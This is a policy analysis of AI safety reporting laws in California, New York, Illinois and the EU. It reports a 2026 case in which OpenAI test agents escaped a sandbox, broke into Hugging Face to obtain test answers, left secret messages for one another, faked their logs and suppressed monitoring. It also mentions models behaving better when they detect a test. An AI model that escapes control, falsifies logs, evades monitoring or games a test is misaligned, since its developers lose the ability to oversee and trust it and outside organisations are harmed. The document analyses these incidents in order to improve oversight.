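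The second category depends on how the laws define catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

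Only the fourth category requires no actual harm. For this category, the model must deceive its developer, so deceiving a customer is not enough. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

| Invented event | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No |
| Thieves copy the weights and use the model in an attack that injures one person | Yes |
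| A model escapes control and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies | Yes |
| A model escapes control and destroys $300 million of data | Probably not |
| A model hides its actions from its developer in a test designed to provoke this | No |
| A model does the same during ordinary work | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

The fourth row is uncertain because the laws do not specify whether a catastrophic risk can "materialize" in an incident that falls short of $1 billion. The last row requires the most judgement. The developer must decide how much a model's behaviour has raised the chance of a catastrophe, and it has a reason to conclude that the increase is small. Hospital staff missed many reportable injuries even when they did not have to make such a calculation.

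The Assembly committee's analysis lists the focus on actual harm among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. This focus keeps trivial events out of the reports but also excludes most near misses, the kind of event that pilots report to NASA.

### A report of a few sentences

California's reporting form must ask for four things:

- the date of the incident
- why it qualifies as a critical safety incident
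- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it involved internal use of a model

A developer could meet these requirements in a few sentences. The law does not specifically require it to name the model, explain the cause or describe what it has done to prevent a repeat. If the developer learns more, it may file an amended report but does not have to.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. This gives the state a second source of reports, though outsiders are unlikely to know about deception inside a company.

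California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Suppose a developer finds alarming logs on 1 March and finishes investigating on 1 April. If the logs alone justify a reasonable belief, New York's deadline is 4 March, while a California developer could argue that it discovered the incident only in April. All three states give developers 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

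The public will see only annual summaries without developers' names. California's first is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because developers do not have to confirm that they had no incidents.

### What SB 53 leaves to the developer

SB 53 specifies which topics a developer's safety framework must cover, but not what the developer must commit to. The developer chooses which capabilities count as dangerous, how to test for them, what precautions to take and whether to hire outside evaluators. It also decides when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.

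CSIS lists assessing and reducing risk among the obligations common to all the frameworks it compared. The Assembly committee's description, that developers must explain "whether and how" they do these things, is closer to SB 53's wording. But the law goes beyond disclosure, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework.

That penalty may encourage vague promises. Suppose one developer promises four weeks of outside testing before each release and another promises "appropriate testing". Both stop testing after two weeks. The first has failed to follow its framework and risks a fine, while the second can argue that two weeks was appropriate. Public pressure may still favour specific promises.

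New York requires somewhat more. Developers must describe "in detail" in their frameworks how they handle each topic, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of who is covered, starting by January 2027.

The laws' effects will depend largely on how officials apply them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says the choices California faces early in implementation include how detailed safety frameworks should be and how to handle incident reports. It defends letting developers design their own practices, since they hold much of the expertise, provided that government can verify their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right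 starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Who checks the reports

SB 53 does not require an outside check. An earlier version would have introduced independent audits in 2030, but legislators removed them and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The law does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

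Employees can provide another check. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. It does not protect contractors. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for complaints and share those complaints with directors every quarter. Illinois has similar rules, but CSIS notes that the RAISE Act has none.

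Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

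The auditor checks whether the developer followed the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. The audit does not directly cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a separate section of the law. An auditor might still find an unreported incident while checking whether the developer followed its own procedures for identifying incidents.

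### Europe's duty to reduce risk

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. A developer cannot meet the duty to reduce risks just by describing its approach. CSIS notes that the Act also covers a wider range of dangers than the state laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

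A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The code sets a deadline of two days for reporting serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories may therefore have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is injured.

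The Act's own reporting duty is less clear. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the duty's scope depends on one definition, and suggests that uncertainty about that scope may contribute to underreporting.

### Comparing the laws

| Feature | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Public for frameworks and transparency reports; state for incidents and internal use | Same as California | Same, plus a public audit report with redactions | Mainly the AI Office, with some public summaries |
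| Form | Free narrative | Free narrative | Free narrative, with machine-readable summaries | Mostly free narrative |
| Who writes the standard | Developer | Developer, though the state can add reporting duties | Developer | The Act and code set general duties; developers fill in much of the detail |
| Verification | No required audit | No required audit | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | AI Office can demand information and evaluate models |
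| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duty to act on the result | Follow its own framework | Follow its own framework | Follow its own framework | Reduce systemic risks |

The penalties differ most for the largest companies. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million in California and $300 million in the EU.

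None of the laws requires developers to report a standard figure that readers could compare, as they can compare British employers' pay gaps. One developer might call a model dangerous if it helps a novice make a weapon, and another only if it helps an expert. Each could truthfully report that its model fell below its own limit, even if the second model was more dangerous. A standard test would solve that problem, but lawmakers would first have to choose one.

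## The first year of AI safety reporting

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before the main duties begin in New York and Illinois. Economists cannot test it as they tested Britain's pay-gap law, because it covers every large developer at once and there are only a few of them. The evidence so far consists of individual cases. These can show that something is possible, for example that a developer can lose control of its models without owing the state a report, but not how often it happens or whether developers would have behaved differently without the law. The known cases are also a skewed sample, since a watchdog, a victim or a journalist had to notice each one. Most involve OpenAI, which may be less careful, more open or more closely watched than its rivals.

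### Whether OpenAI followed its own framework

SB 53 allows the state to fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. The first public accusation of such a breach came in February, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the company's first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the internal document it uses to classify dangerous models. The framework called for extra safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

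OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous", as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). In its view, a model needs the safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It judged that the model lacked such autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

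OpenAI's reading of its framework may be correct. But outsiders can hardly detect a breach when the developer interprets the rule at the time of applying it and also runs the tests used to decide whether it applies. A cleaner option under SB 53 was to change the framework, which a developer may do as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in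 July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published none of the twelve ratings, four for each release. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations, which could cost OpenAI up to $3 million.

OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework and publicly given Astra that framework's highest cyber rating, "critical". Anyone who read the report could therefore learn that Astra was capable of advanced cyberattacks, even without the missing tier. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control, so for that danger readers seem to have received neither the tier nor the underlying information.

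OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, which would answer the charge that it ignored its framework. But SB 53 separately requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model.

California's attorney general enforces SB 53. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December it had published no finding on either complaint. Both complaints therefore remain allegations by one watchdog, and they are not evidence that other developers keep their promises any better.

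The two disputes show how much the wording of a framework matters. Anyone can see when a promised rating is missing or when a British employer has not reported its pay gap, but the February dispute depends on a private judgement about autonomy. Developers that want to avoid accusations therefore have a reason to write more rules as ambiguous as the one in that dispute.

### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable

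In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, apparently to get the answers to OpenAI's test.

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report this. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury, and Arnold and Llerena concluded that none of them applied. The remaining category, for models that deceive their developer, has three conditions.

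| Condition | Reason to think the intrusion met it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls | The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers | They may have used every means available without hiding anything |
| This happened outside a test designed to provoke it | The test measured hacking skill on a set task, not deception or attacks on real companies | The intrusion began during a test of hacking |
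| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents attacked another company without human direction | Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited |

A developer must report only if all three conditions hold. Arnold and Llerena thought the third would be the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking increases the damage an AI system could do, but so do most improvements in model capabilities, and a break-in that injured nobody falls far short of mass casualties.

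Evidence on the first condition later grew stronger. In late August, outside investigators reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking logs is hard to describe as merely using every means available.

On the second condition, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception more broadly, stating that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, because SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself.

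Whether the third condition was met is still debatable. The intrusion resembled two of the events in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, a model escaping its developer's control and a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but it was far smaller than the definition requires. Under SB 53, the developer is the first to judge whether a small incident like this demonstrates a higher risk of a large one.

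California's officials agreed that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". He spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, and before the public knew about the faked logs. OpenAI may have told the office more in private, but the timing still illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the definition, which is that officials need the details a report is supposed to give them in order to decide whether an incident is reportable.

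A spokesperson for the office later defended the threshold to Mission Local, saying the law does not aim to cover every security breach at an AI company. This is a reasonable concern, since banks have shown that an agency can receive too many reports to use. But the threshold excluded all the incidents that came to light in 2026, and a lower one could include some of them without covering every breach. OpenAI has reportedly admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That many short forms would not overwhelm a state office, since NASA handles far more reports from pilots.

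The numbers across the industry might be much larger. Four advocacy groups sued five AI developers on 12 November, alleging in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that companies investigated thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, the state would need a way to rank reports by seriousness.

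OpenAI's failure to file a report therefore looks like a gap in the law rather than evasion by the company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the threshold when the law passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion.

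California might not have learned much from a report anyway. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know to learn from the incident, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warning signs. California does not ask for any of this on its form. OpenAI may have covered some of it in its confidential summaries of internal risk.

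### How the facts came out

The public learned about the intrusion, and others like it, almost entirely by other routes.

| Date in 2026 | Who made it public | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents ran on its own models, one of them unreleased |
| 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic | Its models had broken into outside systems in four incidents during tests |
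| August | Meta | One of its models had hacked another company during testing |
| Late August | OpenAI, and separately METR and Redwood Research | Detailed accounts of what OpenAI's agents did |
| September | Google | Its models had entered real companies' systems during tests |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI had admitted more than 80 losses of control |

KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI has told California that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. A wider definition of a reportable incident would not have helped at that stage, because a developer cannot report what it has not noticed. Hospitals likewise cannot report injuries that staff never recognise. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker security, or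 one that preferred to keep quiet, the attack might still be unknown.

OpenAI then published its own account and gave investigative access to METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report revealed that around 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents communicated and that some had faked their logs, which reflected badly on OpenAI.

However, the investigators had agreed to limits on what they would examine. OpenAI restricted them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. The report is therefore much better evidence about the agents than about the company. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group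 Encode AI, told Mission Local that the report left open what OpenAI knew and when.

Other developers' disclosures followed within weeks. Anthropic described its four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfigured test had connected them to the internet. In late July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed a containment failure, and warned that the other developers' silence did not mean they had none. The warning was justified, as Meta confirmed its incident to CNN in August and The Indian Express reported Google's in September.

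This sequence looks a little like unravelling, in which each disclosure makes the companies that stay silent look more suspicious. Journalists and investigators were also asking questions by then, so some companies may have expected the facts to come out anyway.

Voluntary disclosure was also incomplete. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents it acknowledged to investigators.

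That fraction suggests that a count based on public disclosures would be far too low, even at a company that had disclosed more than most. It does not measure how many incidents SB 53 misses, because it covers only one company and comes from one side in a lawsuit, and the 80 incidents may range from trivial to serious. It also does not show that OpenAI broke a reporting rule. If none of the incidents met the law's threshold, OpenAI was free to publish all 80, only 27, or none.

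### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general began asking OpenAI for more information within weeks of the intrusion. On 3 August, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) announced a joint demand from 15 states. The states also told OpenAI to preserve every record of the breach, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026).

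California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws that apply to companies in any industry, and does not cite SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other law concerns public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares.

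The claim of deception depends on what OpenAI chose to publish. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that it broke its own internal policies. Bonta could hold the company to its published statements without a special disclosure law.

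Bonta wants court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices, repayment of money it obtained improperly, and surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that he is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. There are two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each, the penalties would come to

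80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

This is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of customers OpenAI misled, which could produce a far larger sum. If it doesn't, the court orders would matter much more to OpenAI than the fines.

OpenAI disputes the case. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He pointed to the detailed technical report and the independent one, and said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. The company also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general. Before the suit, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen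 SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

Bonta gives a very different account of OpenAI's cooperation, alleging that it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If he can prove this, OpenAI evaded a legal demand for information, which is more serious than staying silent when SB 53 required no disclosure.

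The investigation has still produced an approximate total of the times OpenAI lost control, which SB 53 did not provide. Subpoenas can therefore reveal part of what a firm knows, but without details, regulators cannot use a total to work out how to prevent the next incident.

The lawsuit could also make developers less open. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If OpenAI had published less, Bonta would have had less to quote. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that when reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. But a company that expects to be sued over false reassurances has a reason to stop making them. It is too early to know which effect will be stronger.

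### A risk report under review

Most checking in 2026 came after something had gone wrong. METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic was an exception, and no state law required it. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims the company did not intend. METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October.

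METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on trust in the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

That last doubt matters more than the agreement. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a reader initially sees a 20 percent chance that the risk is high, and that a developer always reports low risk when the risk is low.

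| | Methods that detect a high risk 90% of the time | Methods that detect it 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the risk is high and the developer detects it | 18% | 4% |
| Chance that the risk is high and the developer misses it | 2% | 16% |
| Chance that the risk is low | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the risk is high, given a report of low risk | 2.4% | 16.7% |

Two developers could honestly publish the same conclusion, but it should nearly eliminate the reader's worry if the developer's methods were good and barely change the reader's mind if they were poor.

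Redaction made the problem worse, because anyone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of Anthropic's monitoring and had no way to know it. The examples that Anthropic withheld led METR to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withholding them may have been justified, for instance if they would have helped someone defeat the monitoring, and it does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. SB 53 allows similar redactions.

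METR's review also went further than the compliance audits Illinois will require, because it assessed whether the evidence justified the conclusion. A single review of Anthropic's risk report cannot show whether other developers' reports are better or worse supported.

### European investigations

The European Commission has more power than California's emergency office, and since August it has been able to restrict the sale of the most capable models. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, and Reuters relayed, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

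The intrusions could expose a gap in European law as well. Under Europe's code of practice, developers should report serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt, which avoids the problem California had with its threshold. But the AI Act exempts some research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers companies' internal tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test, and one of the models they ran on had not been released. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not apply to a dangerous model during internal testing, when its developer is most likely to have switched off its safeguards.

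## Which lessons carry over to AI reporting

About 10,500 British employers report their gender pay gap each year, but only a handful of companies count as large frontier developers. The disasters that AI laws aim to prevent are also rarer than low pay and harder to measure, and publishing some details of a developer's safety work could help an attacker. Because of these differences, only some lessons from older disclosure laws carry over to AI reporting.

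### Few developers and rare disasters

Economists cannot compare firms just above and below SB 53's revenue threshold, as they did with the British size threshold, because a company with revenue just below $500 million has little in common with OpenAI or Google. New York's law starts later, but it covers the same developers, so it doesn't provide a comparison group either. Six reports are also too few to search for odd patterns, such as the excess of pay gaps of exactly zero that researchers could spot among 10,000 reports.

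Checks that need only one filing still work, such as comparing an employer's median pay gap with its pay quarters. Having few reports also helps, because officials can read every safety framework closely. They could estimate how many incidents go unreported by having an auditor examine a random sample of a developer's internal projects, as reviewers did with hospital records.

Catastrophes are too rare to show whether a reporting law works. Suppose the chance of one is 1 percent a year and the law halves it. A decade with no catastrophe would be about 90 percent likely without the law and 95 percent likely with it, so it would be almost no evidence of success. Smaller events, such as agents entering another company's systems, happen often enough to count, but a rising count could mean better detection rather than more events, as it can in hospitals. Reports of small events are therefore more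 useful for learning how safeguards fail than for judging whether a developer has become safer.

### Tests and details that cannot be treated like pay figures

The British evidence on public pressure applies poorly to AI, because newspapers can rank employers by pay gap but there is no agreed measure of an AI model's safety. The evidence on gaming applies better, because gaming depends on what a firm can leave out of its report. Power companies appear to have moved emissions to plants that did not have to report. An AI developer can similarly keep its most capable model for internal use, where SB 53 requires no transparency report.

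Even an honestly reported test result may be wrong, because models can sometimes detect a test and may behave better during it than in ordinary use. This weakens a lesson from the hazard studies, where the best data came from independent inspectors. Inspecting a mine's roof does not change how weak it is, but an outside evaluator who repeats a developer's test may get the same misleading result. Records of what models did during real work are more informative, provided the models cannot alter them.

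Public AI safety reports carry a risk beyond the embarrassment that a published pay gap can cause an employer, because describing a monitoring system can help someone defeat it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, distinguish such safeguards from the methods developers use to shape a model's behaviour in training, which are generally safer to describe. They also warn that if a developer revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its rivals might speed up their own research. So the British and Canadian results are not a good argument for publishing everything. Denmark's result applies better to AI reporting, since its pay reports seem to have worked without publication, although Austria's unpublished reports did not.

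### What should trigger a report

Hospitals missed many injuries because staff did not think they were reportable, and the intrusion into Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold. Both cases support requiring reports of more kinds of events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) recommends requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

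Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or a security failure. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Officials could remove a type of event from the list once they understood it well enough to no longer need reports of it.

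Surprise has a weakness as a legal test, because the developer decides what surprised it. A company whose agents had escaped 80 times could argue that it expected the next escape and so didn't have to report it. A list of events that developers must always report, such as any unauthorised entry into an outside system, would prevent this. The surprise test could then cover events that nobody thought to list.

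OpenAI's own proposal is narrower. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company asked in August for SB 53 to cover models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That fits the Hugging Face intrusion well, but would leave out a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety research. A bill introduced in Congress in June would instead make developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

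A broad trigger could produce too many useless reports, as happened when banks facing heavy fines overwhelmed investigators with them. Arnold and Llerena argue that covering a wide range of events is reasonable if each report is short, and that lawmakers can require longer reports for only the most serious events. That seems right if a few developers file perhaps hundreds of forms a year, but if they file thousands, the state would need to sort them.

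Any reporting trigger for frontier developers will miss some incidents. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Because the developer of such a model may never learn how people use it, Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting that does not rely on the largest companies.

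### Fixed fields or a narrative

California asks for "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Free text lets developers describe something new, but also leave out whatever is embarrassing. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, found a similar problem in a California law on training data, which lets developers publish their disclosures in any format. The paper recommends a common format and a single website. It also advises against requiring information that nobody can verify, unless the law creates a way to check it.

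An incident form could follow both recommendations. In this invented example, an "agent-hour" means one AI agent running for one hour.

| Field | What could contradict it | Gaming it invites |
|---|---|---|
| When the incident started and ended | Logs kept by the company that was attacked | Count only the final stage |
| When the developer noticed, and who noticed first | Warnings from outsiders, alerts from the monitoring system | Ignore alerts that nobody had confirmed |
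| Number of agents and total agent-hours | The start and end times, computing records | Split one incident into several small ones |
| Outside systems entered | Reports from the organisations affected | List only the break-ins that others know about |
| Model used, and whether it was public | Transparency reports, internal-use summaries | Give each version a new name |
| Safeguards switched off | The written plan for the test | Describe an unusual setting as routine |
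| Earlier similar incidents | The developer's previous reports | Define "similar" narrowly |
| What the developer will fix, and by when | Its next report, or an auditor's visit | Promise something easy |

Suppose a developer reports that 50 agents were involved between 9 a.m. on 2 March and 9 p.m. on 4 March. That is 60 hours, so the agents could have run for at most 50 × 60 = 3,000 agent-hours. If the form gives a total of 4,500, at least one figure is wrong, and the state's website could reject the form immediately. Suppose the developer also reports that its monitoring caught the problem at 10 a.m. on 3 March. If the victim can produce a warning that it emailed to the developer at 8 a.m. that day, the victim spotted the problem before the developer's monitoring did.

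Checking the arithmetic would catch careless developers more often than dishonest ones, who would make their figures agree. The victim's email is better evidence because the developer cannot edit it. But an outside record exists only if someone outside noticed, and some developers run their own data centres, so they would hold the computing records themselves. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and finding more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions. The preserved logs should be stored where the agents cannot write to them, because OpenAI's agents faked their logs.

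The form should still include a narrative. Arnold and Llerena list questions that need a proper explanation, such as what instructions and incentives the agents had and how the models differed from public versions. They also note that officials often won't know what to ask until after a serious event, and will need the power to demand more information.

### Public or confidential

Charnock and colleagues propose publishing a general summary of how developers use their models internally and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Of the sixteen or so questions they suggest, four take priority:

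- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safeguards it has in place
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

The last question could give readers a figure to compare across developers. If one developer's experts reviewed 90 percent of changes and another's reviewed 20 percent, journalists could ask about the difference. But a developer could raise its figure by having experts approve changes at a glance, which is presumably why the question also covers the method.

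A public summary can mislead even if nothing in it is false. METR found that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence had suggested, and it could discover this only because it had access to material the company had withheld from the public. An outsider with access to the full report should therefore state publicly whether the summary is fair. Such a statement reveals no secrets and takes little extra work once the outsider has read the report.

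Confidential reports also need a reader who can use them. DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Arnold and Llerena criticize some state laws for restricting who can see the internal-use summaries, which are more likely to matter for national security. They want governments to exchange information with allies and to warn companies that have the same vulnerability. Wider sharing raises the risk of a leak, so access should depend on what each recipient can do with the information.

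### Reports at release or on a schedule

Tying reports to a model's release is convenient for developers, who already write system cards then, but serious incidents can happen earlier. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while one of the models running them was still unreleased. Charnock and colleagues favour a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer significantly changes how it uses its models internally. Arnold and Llerena report that METR and similar organisations have argued that a regular schedule also removes the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch.

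Frequent reporting can lead developers to copy their earlier reports. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the length of each report should depend on how much the risk has changed, so that a developer with little new to describe could mostly reaffirm its last one. They also acknowledge that a duty to report "significant change" relies on developers to monitor themselves. The 90-day deadline limits this problem, because overlooking a change can delay a report by three months at most.

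Every periodic report should include a signed statement of how many incidents occurred, even if there were none. This would make a lack of reported incidents easier to interpret, as American carmakers' monthly crash reports once did. Urgent events would still need a separate notice. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first, then a full report once the developer has dealt with the problem.

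### Who checks

SB 53 does not provide for routine checks, so enforcement relies on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Whistleblowers may not make up for the lack of checks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed whom the law protects.

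American food labeling shows the risk of relying on a disclosure law when officials rarely check compliance. Shen and colleagues recount that in 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that the labels on 48 percent of products misstated vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

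Outside evaluators can check AI developers when the developers cooperate. Charnock and colleagues describe a METR assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models. In a separate exercise, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. This kind of test is less affected by models recognising an evaluation, because a person carries out the attack.

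When access is voluntary, the developer sets its limits, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion. GovAI therefore wants mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified European authorities of the intrusion, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition also asks for mandatory independent audits.

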